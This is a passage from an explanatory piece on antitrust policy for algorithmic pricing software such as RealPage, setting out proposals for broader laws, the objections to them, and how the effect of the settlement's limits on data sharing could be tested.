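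Supporters of broader laws argue that buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it. The law has focused on communication partly because nobody could inspect the pricing rules in a manager's head. Investigators can inspect or test a program, so Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could prohibit particular rules, such as one that responds to price cuts in order to keep prices high. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately address RealPage and proposes new laws targeting the essential features of its scheme. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of harm accumulated, firms that broke competition law could have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and liability could extend to the software's suppliers.

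The main objection is that competition also requires firms to respond to each other. A law that does not distinguish competitive price matching from collusion would discourage ordinary price cuts. At the error rates in the screening example, a rule that punished every flagged market would punish three innocent ones for each guilty one. Broad laws could also prohibit useful software. Chen warns that New York's law could cover ordinary analysis of public rents. He also warns that laws against using competitors' private data could threaten services like Uber, because one court has accepted the view that Uber's drivers are competitors who share data with the company. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rental software lowered rents in the recession, which is another reason for caution.

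Chen adds that changing the definition of an agreement would miss harms that occur without collusion, such as the harm from fast and slow repricing. She prefers rules about what data programs use, how the programs are designed and who supplies them. Such rules are easier to follow than a general ban on tacit collusion, because a firm can check which data its software uses but may not know what strategy the software has learned.

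The evidence does not yet show which rule would lower prices. The RealPage settlement's limits on data sharing should reduce rents if the software raised them by pooling private data, but rents could stay high if the cause was a demand model that ignores competitors. Researchers could test this by comparing rents in buildings that use RealPage's software with those in similar buildings, before and after the limits take effect.
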